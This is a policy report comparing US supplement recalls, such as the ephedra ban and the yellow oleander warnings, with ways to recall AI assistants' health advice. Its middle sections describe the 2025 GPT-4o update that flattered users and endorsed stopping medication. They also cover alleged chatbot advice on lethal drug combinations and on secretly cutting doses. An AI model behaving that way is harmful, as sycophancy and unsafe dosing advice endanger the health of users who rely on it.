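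The recommendation that developers state exactly whom a tool helps, and how, also conflicts with the intended-use test, because a company that promises its tool will relieve depression is describing a medical device. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot, shut down while seeking FDA approval. Cooper and colleagues attribute the shutdown partly to the agency's uncertainty about how to regulate the chatbot and partly to competitors that never applied for approval.

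A general assistant doesn't fit any single row of the table either, because it can offer sleep tips in one message and respond to thoughts of suicide in the next. Cooper and colleagues leave this problem to future research. The comparisons may work better for individual conversations than for whole products, with the developer's duties increasing as the user's problem becomes more serious.

### Evidence for an error rate

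Before a company promotes an AI assistant for health, regulators could require evidence of how often the assistant gives dangerous advice. The company could collect that evidence, even though it can't have evidence for every sentence the assistant will write.

Suppose a company wants to advertise that its assistant is safe to ask about medicines. Testers run *N* realistic conversations and find no dangerous answers. The true error rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because the chance of seeing no errors in *N* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting that chance at 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of roughly 3 ÷ *N*. So 300 error-free conversations support a claim that fewer than 1% of answers are dangerous, and 3,000 support a claim of fewer than one in 1,000.

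If 1% of the 230 million people who discuss their health with ChatGPT each week asked one question about stopping a medicine, an error rate of even one in 1,000 would produce 2,300 dangerous answers a week. A regulator would have to decide what rate is tolerable for each kind of question, and compare it with what would happen if people used a search engine or waited a long time for an appointment instead.

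An average error rate can also be much lower than the rate for a particular illness. In the triage test of ChatGPT Health, the error rate across all the emergencies was 17%, but nearly all the missed emergencies were asthma attacks, so a person with asthma could learn little about their own risk from the average. Companies would need to report separate rates for different illnesses and groups of users. They would also need to test with real people, who did much worse with chatbots in the British trial than simulated patients did.

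Regulators have already challenged figures like these, including Workado's 98%. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, but agreed to explain how it calculated any such number in its marketing.

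Companies would have an incentive to choose easy test questions, much as POM Wonderful chose its most flattering study of pomegranate juice. Regulators could require them to register the test in advance, publish every result and repeat the test when the model changes. A good rate also shouldn't excuse a company for an individual injury, such as a heart attack in a man who followed advice to stop his statin, even if 999 other people got better advice.

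Under present law, a company needs evidence only if it makes a claim. A company that promoted its assistant for health would have to support that claim, but a rival using the same model could skip testing if it didn't advertise the assistant for health, even if the assistant answered the same health questions. The FTC could narrow this gap by treating a dedicated health feature as an implied claim that its answers are reliable. To cover assistants sold without any health claims, lawmakers would have to make testing depend on whether people use them for health.

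## How are dangerous supplements removed from sale?

A supplement can be poisonous even if its maker advertises it honestly, so rules on claims can't remove the danger. In the United States, getting the product out of shops and homes usually falls to the company that sold it. The FDA asks companies to recall supplements far more readily than it orders them to, and when it decided to ban an ingredient, the ban took years.

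### From a letter to a ban

The FDA has seven main ways to get a supplement off the market. They run roughly from mildest to strongest, but the agency can skip steps or use several at once.

1. It sends a warning letter, which tells a company what law it is breaking. A letter carries no penalty, but it can be enough. Several firms that sold synthetic ephedrine as a supplement withdrew their products after receiving one.
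2. It asks the company to recall the product voluntarily. The company writes the announcement, and the FDA posts it online.
3. It warns the public itself, which it can do without the company's agreement. On 23 October 2026 the FDA reported that more samples of a product called Natural Fuel For Men contained undeclared tadalafil, the prescription drug in Cialis. The seller, Green Lumber (2026), began a recall on 19 November, nearly four weeks later.
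4. It blocks imports. Once the FDA puts a foreign firm or product on an import alert, border staff can hold the shipments without testing each one. This doesn't affect stock already in the country.
5. It asks a federal court to let it seize the stock. In October 2001 the government moved against $2.8 million worth of synthetic ephedrine products with supplement labels. The manufacturer agreed the next year to their destruction.
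6. It orders a recall, a power it has had since 2011.
7. It bans an ingredient, by issuing a regulation that makes every supplement containing it illegal.

A mandatory recall and a ban have different legal tests. To order a recall, the FDA must find a reasonable probability that the product is adulterated or that its label omits a major allergen, such as milk or peanuts. It must also find a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death. To ban an ingredient, the FDA must normally prove that it poses a "significant or unreasonable risk" under DSHEA. That risk is judged by the use the label directs, or by ordinary use if the label gives no directions.

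The FDA can order a recall on less certain evidence than it needs for a ban, but only if the likely harm is serious, and the order covers one company's product. A ban can be based on a less serious danger, and it applies to every seller at once, so a whole industry has a reason to fight it.

### Ephedra

Ephedra, also called ma huang, is a plant that contains ephedrine and related stimulants, which raise blood pressure and heart rate much as adrenaline does. In the 1990s companies sold ephedra for weight loss, energy and athletic performance, and the FDA began to receive reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths among users.

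The agency consulted its outside advisers about the problem in October 1995 and August 1996. In June 1997 it proposed to outlaw supplements with 8 milligrams or more of ephedrine-type stimulants per serving, or with directions that would lead people to take 24 milligrams or more a day. The proposal would also have required labels with an instruction to stop after seven days, and banned companies from mixing ephedra with other stimulants.

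GAO reviewed the FDA's ephedra proposal in 1999 and agreed that ephedra could cause serious harm. But it criticised the FDA for basing the dose and duration limits on adverse event reports, which were too weak to show what dose or length of use was dangerous. The FDA withdrew those limits in April 2000. The proposals for a warning label and a ban on mixing stimulants remained, but neither had taken effect yet.

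Better evidence accumulated slowly. The consumer group Public Citizen petitioned for a full ban in September 2001, citing poison-centre cases that had risen from 211 in 1997 to 407 in 1999. In 2003 a RAND Corporation review for the National Institutes of Health identified 21 "sentinel events", cases including strokes, heart attacks and deaths in which investigators had excluded other causes with reasonable certainty. The review also found limited evidence that ephedra helped people lose weight, but only in the short term. That July, GAO testified about the thousands of complaints that Metabolife had kept from the FDA.

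The FDA announced the ban in February 2004, and it took effect on 12 April. The agency's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) explained for the first time how it interpreted "unreasonable risk". A risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the product's benefits, so even a small chance of serious harm can be too much when the product does little good. The government doesn't have to prove that the product injured any particular person, but it does need evidence of danger. The FDA accepted that isolated adverse event reports might not be enough without support from pharmacology or clinical studies.

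Under that test, the FDA weighed the modest, temporary weight loss from ephedra against the risk of stroke, heart attack and death. It concluded that warning labels could not reduce the danger enough, because long-term users would need a doctor's supervision. The ban did not cover ephedrine in approved medicines, including some non-prescription asthma drugs.

### How much proof did the ban need?

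Nutraceutical Corporation, which sold ephedra with a recommended dose of 10 milligrams a day or less, sued the FDA. The government's lawyers, Clement, Keisler and colleagues, later described the dispute to the Supreme Court in *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach*. The company won at first, when a federal judge in Utah ruled in 2005 that DSHEA contains nothing about comparing risks with benefits, and that such a comparison would in practice make companies prove their products worked. The judge also ruled that the FDA needed evidence about the low dose Nutraceutical recommended, and that saying nobody could identify a safe dose was not enough.

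The FDA had no clinical trials at that dose. It had instead commissioned an analysis from Mario Inchiosa. He started from a published study in which small infusions of epinephrine (adrenaline) raised people's heart rate and blood pressure. Ephedrine has similar effects but is weaker, so Inchiosa adjusted for the difference. He also widened the margins of error to avoid overstating the danger. His calculation suggested that 9 milligrams a day might be dangerous and that no dose could be considered safe. The Utah judge dismissed the analysis as "a hypothetical mathematical model".

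In August 2006 a federal appeals court reversed the decision. It held that the word "unreasonable" requires comparing risks with benefits, and that the burden of proof had stayed on the FDA because the agency had gathered the evidence itself. The court accepted Inchiosa's method and found that the FDA had shown by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the risk was unreasonable at any dose.

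The evidence on low doses was the weakest part of the FDA's case, because it came from a related substance taken in a different way. But makers don't have to run trials, and the FDA thought sponsoring one would be unethical after so many reports of serious harm. If the judges had insisted on trials, a company could have escaped the ban by choosing a dose that nobody had studied.

DSHEA's instruction that judges should not defer to the FDA did not help Nutraceutical, because two appeals courts held that it does not apply when a company challenges a regulation. The FDA therefore received the deference that judges then ordinarily gave to agencies. The Supreme Court has since ended such deference, so a future ban would lose some of that protection, although the court in Nutraceutical's case thought the statute was clear anyway.

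The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2007, more than eleven years after the advisers first met. The FDA took eight and a half of those years to put the ban into effect, and the appeals court took another two years and four months to uphold it. According to the government's lawyers, this was the first time the FDA had banned a dietary supplement.

### Why it took so long

The design of the law caused much of the delay. DSHEA let companies sell ephedra without testing it, so the FDA had few good trials. The agency also had to rely largely on voluntary reports of harm. The RAND review and the Metabolife records became available only in the last two years before the ban.

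The FDA's choices also slowed the process. When it proposed a limit of 8 milligrams in 1997, it had to show why that particular amount was dangerous. The total ban in 2004 rested on a comparison of risks and benefits, which didn't depend on a precise number and which the statute already allowed in 1997. The agency also asked for public comments four times and received more than 48,000, including over 41,000 form letters, most of which opposed further restrictions.

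People disagreed even then about whether to blame the law or the agency. One public interest group told the FDA that the delay showed how hard DSHEA was to use, while the senders of thousands of form letters said the agency had all the power it needed. In November 1997, a federal commission on supplement labels had urged the FDA to take "swift enforcement action" over dangers such as ephedra. But if the FDA had banned ephedra that year with only the reports it had, it probably would have lost in court, since it nearly lost later with far stronger evidence.

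### The power to order a recall

The FDA could not order a company to recall a supplement until January 2011, when Congress gave it that power in the Food Safety Modernization Act. The act covers supplements as well as ordinary food. Under the procedure in the FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Mandatory Food Recalls* (2018), the company gets several chances to act before the FDA orders a recall.

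The FDA first writes to the company, offering it the chance to stop distributing the product and recall it voluntarily. If the company refuses or misses the deadline, the FDA may order it to stop distribution and to tell other businesses to stop. The company can then have an informal hearing, which must take place within two days of the order. The FDA can order a recall only after that, and only the Commissioner can sign the recall order. Officials may rely on laboratory tests, inspections, complaints or patterns of illness, and they can consider the company's refusal to act.

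Ordering a recall is much faster than a ban, but the FDA has seldom done it. In the 2014 fiscal year, the agency reported using its recall authority for only the second time, and it sent only the letter that begins the process, according to Food Safety News' *FDA Exercised FSMA Recall Authority for OxyElite Pro Dietary Supplements*. It did not order a company to recall food until April 2018, more than seven years after Congress gave it the power.

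In 2013, doctors in Hawaii saw a cluster of patients with severe liver damage who had taken OxyElite Pro, a weight-loss supplement from the Dallas company USPlabs. An FDA statement reprinted in Bill Marler's *FDA Steps up and forces recall of OxyElite Pro* linked the product to dozens of cases of liver failure and hepatitis, in which one patient died and several needed transplants.

USPlabs first stopped selling the product in the United States but insisted it was safe. The FDA then told USPlabs that the agency could order it to stop distribution if it did not recall the product voluntarily. On 9 November USPlabs announced a nationwide recall of all lots and sizes of the affected products. It also agreed to destroy warehouse stock with a retail value of about $22 million.

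USPlabs (2013) announced the recall as voluntary and called it "a precautionary measure" while investigators looked for the cause. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the FDA would have forced the recall if USPlabs had not acted. Companies may give in partly because they can then choose how to word the announcement. After a mandatory recall, the FDA must make sure that a press release names the product and describes its dangers, and the company has a public record of having refused.

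Nobody can say how much the threat influenced USPlabs, because the company also faced a warning letter, public health alerts, likely lawsuits and a cluster of illnesses that was hard to explain away. But making the threat required very little of the FDA, and the company gave in within weeks.

The threat of a mandatory recall does not always persuade a company to act. Triangle Pharmanaturals sold kratom, a leaf from Southeast Asia with opioid-like effects. The FDA found salmonella in four samples of its products and asked for a voluntary recall, but the company failed to cooperate. On 3 April 2018 the agency ordered it to recall all its food products containing powdered kratom, the first order of its kind (Kaur and Ellison, 2018, *FDA Issues First Mandatory Recall Order*).

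The FDA also considered kratom itself dangerous, but it based the order on the salmonella. In a statement quoted by Food Safety News, it said it was pursuing its concerns about kratom separately. The danger from salmonella was much easier to prove than that clean kratom was likely to kill or seriously injure people, because a laboratory can find salmonella in a packet and the FDA already treats it as a serious danger in food that people eat without cooking. However, an order based on salmonella does not stop another company from selling clean kratom.

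### Do recalled products disappear?

Pieter Cohen, the Harvard researcher who criticised the disclaimer change, led the best-known test of whether recalls work, published in *JAMA* in 2014. His team looked for supplements that companies had recalled between 2009 and 2012 because of hidden drugs, and bought 27 that were still on sale at least eight months later. Laboratory tests found a banned drug in 18 of them, usually the same drug that had led to the recall.

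Companies had recalled 274 such products in that period, and the researchers tested only about a tenth of them, so the finding does not mean that two-thirds of all recalls fail. Many of the untested products may have left the market or come back under new names. But for a product still on sale under its old name, a past recall was no sign that the maker had fixed it.

According to the FDA's *Recalls, Market Withdrawals, & Safety Alerts* (2024), the agency marks a recall as "terminated" when it decides that the company has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the product and has disposed of it properly. This status reflects the FDA's judgment of the company's efforts, so it doesn't show how many bottles were returned or how many people stopped taking the product.

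Recalls also deal with one product at a time, so they can't keep an ingredient out of the market. DMAA is a synthetic stimulant that companies have put in diet pills and pre-workout powders. It can raise blood pressure and lead to a heart attack, and the FDA doesn't accept it as a lawful supplement ingredient. An early version of OxyElite Pro contained it. USPlabs said it had not made or distributed that version since early 2013, according to International Business Times' *Diet Pill Recall 2013* (2013).

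More than thirteen years later, companies are still recalling products that contain DMAA. In October 2026, Leader Formulas (2026) of Texas recalled one lot of a powder called RAPTURE. In November, Advanced Nutritional Supplements (2026) of Pennsylvania recalled every lot and flavour of PRE-FORMANCE BLACK after FDA tests found DMAA that was not listed on the label. Customers who knew about DMAA could not have avoided it by checking that product's ingredients.

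The two notices name different but closely related chemicals. RAPTURE contained 1,3-dimethylamylamine, the usual form of DMAA, while the November notice lists the 1,4 version, which has the same atoms in a slightly different arrangement. A manufacturer can get around any rule that names a single substance by switching to a close relative.

### Yellow oleander sold as tejocote

Tejocote is a Mexican hawthorn whose root some companies sell for weight loss. In September 2023 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that several "tejocote root" products were yellow oleander, a poisonous plant that can disturb the heart's rhythm and kill. The FDA began buying and testing other brands and has kept adding to a public warning since.

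The FDA added three more products to its public warning about toxic yellow oleander on 17 September 2026. That brought the total to 33, according to Food Safety News' *FDA issues public warning about more products containing toxic yellow oleander* (2026). The FDA groups them into 28 entries and records what each seller did.

| Outcome in September 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Seller announced a recall | 12 |
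| FDA could not contact the seller, or the seller did not reply | 9 |
| Seller refused a recall but took down its listings | 3 |
| Seller had not committed to a recall | 3 |
| FDA had recommended a recall, with no answer recorded | 1 |

Fewer than half of the entries led to a recall, even though laboratory tests had found a potentially fatal poison in every product. In March 2024 the FDA said it was considering other legal ways to remove all the products from sale, but no entry lists a mandatory recall, and the agency has not explained why. A lack of evidence is unlikely to be the reason, because the legal test for a mandatory recall looks easy to meet when a poisonous plant is sold under another plant's name.

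A recall does not always end the problem, even when the seller agrees to it. One of the new entries is for Niwali tejocote capsules from Global Mix, a New York company that had already recalled another Niwali tejocote product, according to an older entry in the same table. Global Mix (2026) announced the latest recall on 21 September, four days after the FDA's warning. The FDA bought the new samples through eBay and another online marketplace. It does not say when the company made them, so they could be old stock.

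### What a recall depends on

Someone has to identify a dangerous product before anyone can recall it. The FDA suspects that other tejocote brands contain yellow oleander, but it lists only those that have failed a test. Buyers can't tell which products contain the poison, because the labels say tejocote. It has also turned up in weight-loss products that don't mention tejocote, and two products added to the list in August 2026 contained a hidden drug as well. A seller who changes the name on the bottle can stay off the list until someone tests the renamed product.

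A recall also requires a seller the FDA can find. In nearly a third of the tejocote entries, the agency could not reach the seller or got no reply. The table lists the Alipotec brand under five sellers. Two announced recalls, Amazon refused but removed its listings, and the FDA could not contact the other two. Ordering a recall would not necessarily help, because the FDA must address the order to whoever is responsible for registering the facility that made or held the product. Reformers have long wanted a compulsory list of products, which would at least give inspectors a name to start with.

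Taking down a listing prevents new sales but doesn't help people who already have the product. Online shops can reach them most easily because they have their customers' email addresses. A company that supplies gyms and corner shops may not know who bought its powder, so it has to rely on a press release. People who have finished the bottle have nothing to return, but they still need to hear the warning. The FDA advises people who have taken any of the yellow oleander products to contact a health care provider immediately, even if they stopped some time ago.

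## What would it mean to recall an AI assistant's health guidance?

A supplement recall works only if the FDA can identify the dangerous product, find a seller who will act, and reach the people who still have it. Users of an AI assistant have nothing to return, so recalling the assistant means changing how it answers or switching it off. The law can treat such steps as a recall. The EU's AI Act defines the recall of an AI system to include "disabling the use" of it, and FDA rules count the repair of a medical device as a recall even if the device stays with its owner.

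### Where the model runs

OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so a change there reaches every user without anyone installing or returning anything.

Many health apps use a model that the app's maker rents from another firm. The app maker can switch off the app or change the instructions it gives the model, but it can't fix the model itself. The supplier can, though it may not know what the app does or who uses it. Suppliers often let developers keep using a particular version of a model so that updates don't disrupt their products. An app that does this avoids bad updates but keeps faults that the supplier has corrected in newer versions.

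Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. Its maker can take down the download page and publish a better version, but cannot change the copies people already have. Llama 4 Maverick, which scored worst in the NOHARM test, is an open-weight model, and existing copies will keep giving the same kinds of answers even if Meta releases better models. A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can still replace it.

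| | Hosted assistant | App on another firm's model | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the version | The provider can, if it keeps records | The two firms may each know only part | Anyone with the same files can |
| Correcting it | The provider, for everyone, within hours or days | The app maker or the supplier, depending on the fault | Only the person running it |
| Reaching users | The provider, if they have accounts | The app maker, if they have accounts | Usually nobody |

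An open-weight model's files stay the same, so investigators can test the exact model that gave a dangerous answer, even years later. With a hosted model, they can do this only if the provider has kept the old version.

### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI showed how quickly a provider can withdraw a faulty model. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. In one exchange that circulated online, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication.

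Many users complained, and AI experts and former technology executives raised concerns. OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions given to the model with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem and less than two to reverse it.

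OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. None of the tests measured it. The automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. The company had also begun training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Users' approval therefore probably contributed to the problem and made it harder to detect.

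OpenAI tested answers about health and suicide before releasing models. But it had used its tests for made-up facts mostly to track progress, and a bad result did not usually block a release. It promised to change this.

A dangerous answer about a medicine would be harder to catch than the flattery. The flattery affected conversations on every subject, so people could compare examples within hours. If a dosing error occurred in only one conversation in 10,000, people would have few examples to compare. OpenAI's speed is good evidence that a provider can correct a known fault quickly, but it doesn't show that one will find a rare fault.

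Restoring an old version also brings back its faults. Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old college student in California, died on 31 May 2025, a month after the reversal. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that GPT-4o had given him personalised drug combinations that killed him (PPC Land, 2026). They say it told him he could safely combine Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug, with kratom (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuit as Texas Couple Alleges ChatGPT Role*). They also allege that ChatGPT had refused to give him harmful guidance until OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024 (Analytics Insight, *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Guided Teen's Drug Use*). If they are right, going back to an earlier GPT-4o would not have restored the refusals.

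### Google's liver-test answers

In January 2026 Google withdrew some health answers from AI Overviews, the summaries it shows above search results. The *Guardian* had found that these answers listed "normal" ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity. Some ranges differed substantially from medical guidance. Health professionals warned that people with serious liver disease might think their results were normal and delay care, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

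Google removed its AI summaries for two questions, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests (Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*). It acted on particular phrases and left other health searches alone, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). The *Guardian* could still get a summary by typing "lft reference range". Storyboard18 reported that hours later the reworded searches no longer produced summaries, but Google still invited users to ask the same questions in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search.

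Google told the *Guardian* that it does "not comment on individual removals within Search" (Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information*). Outsiders therefore had to keep trying variations of search queries to find out what it had withdrawn.

### Correcting one wrong dose

Suppose a company updates its assistant on Monday, and the new version sometimes tells people with rheumatoid arthritis to take methotrexate every day. Arthritis patients take this drug once a week, and some have died after taking it daily by mistake. On Thursday, a pharmacist reports one of the answers.

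The company could block the topic within hours by making the assistant refuse any question that mentions methotrexate. The block would miss people who misspell the name or write "my arthritis pills". The assistant would also refuse to answer a woman who has already taken three daily doses and needs to be told to get medical help immediately.

Changing the system prompt is equally fast. The company could add a line saying that people take methotrexate for arthritis once a week. But if the line is carelessly worded, the assistant might tell a cancer patient whose doctors have prescribed several daily doses that the prescription is wrong. The model may also fail to follow the line in some conversations, as GPT-4 and Llama 3 failed to follow instructions from Weissman's team to stay within the FDA's limits.

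The company could instead restore last week's version, as OpenAI did. That would remove everything else in Monday's update. If the update had made the assistant better at recognising a worsening asthma attack, people with asthma would lose that improvement.

Retraining takes longer but could correct the answer however people phrase the question. It can also change other behaviour unintentionally. OpenAI thought that several adjustments to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to make it sycophantic. A model retrained to be careful about methotrexate might start refusing questions about other medicines.

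On Thursday, the company's best response would probably be to change the instructions and replace the assistant's answers on methotrexate doses with a fixed message giving the weekly schedule for arthritis and the signs of an overdose. If testers also found errors about other drugs, the company should restore the old version. Before releasing a retrained model, it would need to test the model on unrelated emergencies and ordinary questions as well as methotrexate.

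These methods work less well when the danger builds up over a long series of conversations. Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT by 2025, in Chinese. In *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, Dupré (2026) reports that Wan asked if they could cut her pills without telling her doctor, and the chatbot answered "yes, you can absolutely do that". She later died of a seizure. Her family sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached her to reduce her medicine. OpenAI could train ChatGPT to discourage people from secretly cutting their doses, but it would struggle to find everyone the chatbot had already encouraged, because the wording would vary between conversations.

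### Version labels and a public log

A doctor treating a methotrexate overdose would want to know whether the patient had used the faulty version of an AI assistant. Supplement bottles carry lot numbers so that faulty batches can be identified. The name GPT-4o would not have been enough to identify a version, because OpenAI released five major updates under that name in its first year. Between 24 and 29 April 2025, a user might have had the old model, the new one, the new one with revised instructions, or the old one again. During each changeover, two users could have asked the same question at the same moment and reached different versions.

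Gorijavolu and colleagues point out that a clinical trial specifies the exact drug formulation or device version, while studies of consumer chatbots often can't identify the exact version tested. They want companies to label versions and publish meaningful logs of changes that affect health guidance. A useful label would cover the model, system prompt, safety filters and memory features, because changing any of them can alter an answer. If the company saved the label with each conversation, a doctor could copy it into a report.

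The log entry for the methotrexate fault might record the wrong advice, the correction, when the faulty version went live, and when the company replaced it. Researchers could then check whether the correction worked, and doctors would know which dates to ask patients about.

Companies could reasonably object that they adjust their products constantly, so a complete log would be unreadable, and that it might help people get around safety filters. To address this, they could log only changes that affect health answers and leave out the wording of filters. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, but that promise doesn't require it to label each version.

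In December 2025, a bipartisan coalition of 42 Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies about harmful chatbot responses. They asked the companies to log incidents and corrections publicly and to publish their response times, suggesting 24 hours for high-risk responses. They also asked for proven recall procedures, citing a Consumer Product Safety Commission checklist for businesses. The coalition gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025).

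### Telling people who already have the advice

Correcting an AI assistant doesn't help someone who has already read the wrong dose and closed the app. But unlike many supplement sellers, an AI company may know exactly whom to warn, and its warning can quote the mistake and correct it.

Suppose 5,000 people asked an assistant about methotrexate, and it told 40 of them to take it daily. Software searching the logs flags 60 conversations, including 36 of the 40. If the company wrote only to those 60 people, it would alarm 24 unnecessarily and miss four who were in danger. It could instead send all 5,000 a short message saying that the assistant may have given a wrong dose, that people take methotrexate for arthritis once a week, and that anyone who has taken it daily should get medical help immediately. The broader warning would worry more people unnecessarily, but that is justified when the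 mistake can kill within days.

The company would be unable to reach some people, including those who used the assistant without an account. Others may have asked on behalf of a parent, who would get the warning only if the user passed it on. The company would also have to act before its logs expired.

A recall would intrude on users' privacy. To find the 40 people, the company must search conversations about illness, and a notification on a shared phone could then reveal the illness to a partner or employer. Methotrexate can also treat an ectopic pregnancy, so a message that named the drug might expose something far more sensitive than arthritis. The company could reduce the risk by sending a neutral notice that asks the user to log in, then showing the details only in the original conversation. It could also have software do the search and delete the list of names afterwards.

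Such notices have precedents. The FTC ordered DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer" company, to warn past subscribers about the limits of its legal features. EU product safety law requires businesses that recall consumer goods to directly notify every affected customer they can identify, though it is less clear whether this applies to an AI assistant. A company may fear that plaintiffs will use its notice against it in court. Lawmakers could protect honest notices, as they protected supplement firms' reports of harm.

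The state attorneys general want companies to notify users who were exposed to potentially harmful "sycophantic or delusional" responses. Their letter defines "delusional" broadly enough to cover anything false or likely to mislead, and even responses that make the chatbot seem human. If companies sent notices for every such response, users would soon stop reading them. A duty to notify makes more sense when the mistake could cause serious harm, the company can correct it in a sentence or two, and users still have time to act. GPT-4o's flattery would mostly not meet these conditions because there was no single false statement to correct, so a public announcement was the better way to warn people.

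### Who could order a recall?

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update by its own choice. If it had refused, no regulator could have forced it to act that week.

The European Commission has gained the most relevant powers since then. On 2 August 2026 it became able to enforce the AI Act's rules for makers of the most advanced models. *Article 93* of the Act lets it request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". Although the Act calls this a request, a company that doesn't comply can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under *Article 92*, the Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model and can ask for its source code.

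The Commission can require a company to reduce a danger when the Commission's evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU. One wrong dose would not meet that test, but a fault that reached millions of people might, because the Act counts serious effects on public health as a possible systemic risk. The Act doesn't set this condition for withdrawal, but the Commission would probably need an equally strong reason to take a widely used model off the market.

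Other powers apply to the assistant as a finished product. Under the amended Act, the Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for most assistants whose makers also built the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and Gemini (European Commission's *Article 75*). The AI Office can inspect a company's European premises, demand access to the assistant and order the company to keep relevant data (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*). The office must notify national authorities before it recalls an assistant from their markets. National authorities generally remain responsible for apps built on another firm's model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

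These powers leave a large gap for health advice. The authorities can require a recall if they find that an assistant breaks the Act (European Commission's *Article 79*). They can act against an assistant that complies but still endangers people's health only if it counts as high-risk (European Commission's *Article 82*). General chatbots usually aren't high-risk, and the Act's accuracy requirements apply only to systems that are. An assistant that told people to take methotrexate daily might therefore comply with every rule that applied to it.

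Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes AI systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks when they go on sale. Their main concern is AI agents that act by themselves, but a chatbot that its maker keeps updating also fits that assumption poorly. Two complaint routes are open under the Act, but neither is designed for an emergency. Individuals can complain to the AI Office about assistants it supervises (CADE Project's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*). An app maker can complain about its model supplier, but it must email a signed form giving its reasons (PPC Land).

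In the United States, the FDA could order a recall if the assistant were a medical device that would probably cause serious harm or death. Device makers must also tell the FDA within 10 working days when they correct a product to reduce a health risk. If a company sold an AI assistant for methotrexate advice as a device, it would have to report a change to the system prompt made for that reason. The company could make the same change to a general assistant without telling the FDA.

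The FTC has no general recall power, but its orders can take an AI product out of use. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled an FTC case over facial recognition that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years and to delete models built from the images it had collected, though it had stopped using the system about three years before the settlement. The FTC could argue that dangerous dosing advice is also an unfair practice, because it causes serious injury that users can't reasonably avoid. But the current FTC has been reluctant to police what AI models write.

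Courts can issue a preliminary injunction, and several people suing OpenAI want some kind of injunction, including a man who alleges that GPT-4o caused his psychological breakdown. In February 2026, a San Francisco court grouped a suit over GPT-4o with similar cases, according to the Tech Justice Law Project. Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI in June (Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026)).

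Samuel Nelson's parents want a court to make OpenAI pause its "healthcare-related products", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. A judge would have to decide what that phrase covers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the obvious candidate, seven months after Nelson died. Pausing only that product would still let people ask the ordinary chatbot about drugs, as Nelson had done.

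## What other checks lie between full approval and none?

A drug must pass the FDA's review before anyone can buy it, while a supplement can go on sale without the agency knowing it exists. For supplements and similar products such as cosmetics and cold remedies, governments have tried arrangements in between, including compulsory registers, lists of permitted ingredients and claims, quick licences and lawsuits. Most of these could be adapted for AI assistants.

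### A register of supplements

The main proposal in Congress is also one of the mildest. The U.S. Senate's *Dietary Supplement Listing Act of 2026* (2026) would require the company named on a supplement's label to send the FDA a copy of the label, the ingredients and their amounts, the directions, the warnings and any health claims. Companies would have 18 months after the law passed to list products already on sale, and would have to list new products by the time they went on the market. Senator Richard Durbin, who had campaigned for mandatory reports of harm two decades earlier, introduced the bill in January 2026.

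The FDA would check that the company had filled in every field, then issue a listing number. The agency would not assess the product, and the bill states that it does not give the FDA power to require approval. Within two years the FDA would have to open a searchable public database, though the amount of each ingredient in a secret blend would stay confidential. If the agency asked where a supplement was made and who supplied its ingredients, the company would have ten days to answer. If a company failed to list a supplement, the product would be misbranded and so illegal to sell.

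Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon, a physician, introduced the *Dietary Supplement Listing Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026. Her version cuts the ten days to five and puts the listing number on the label. An online marketplace could then refuse any product without a valid number, which would be much easier than checking each one by name.

Both bills would authorise about $6.6 million a year after the first year. If 100,000 supplements are on sale, that is about $66 each, enough to run a database but not to test the supplements' contents.

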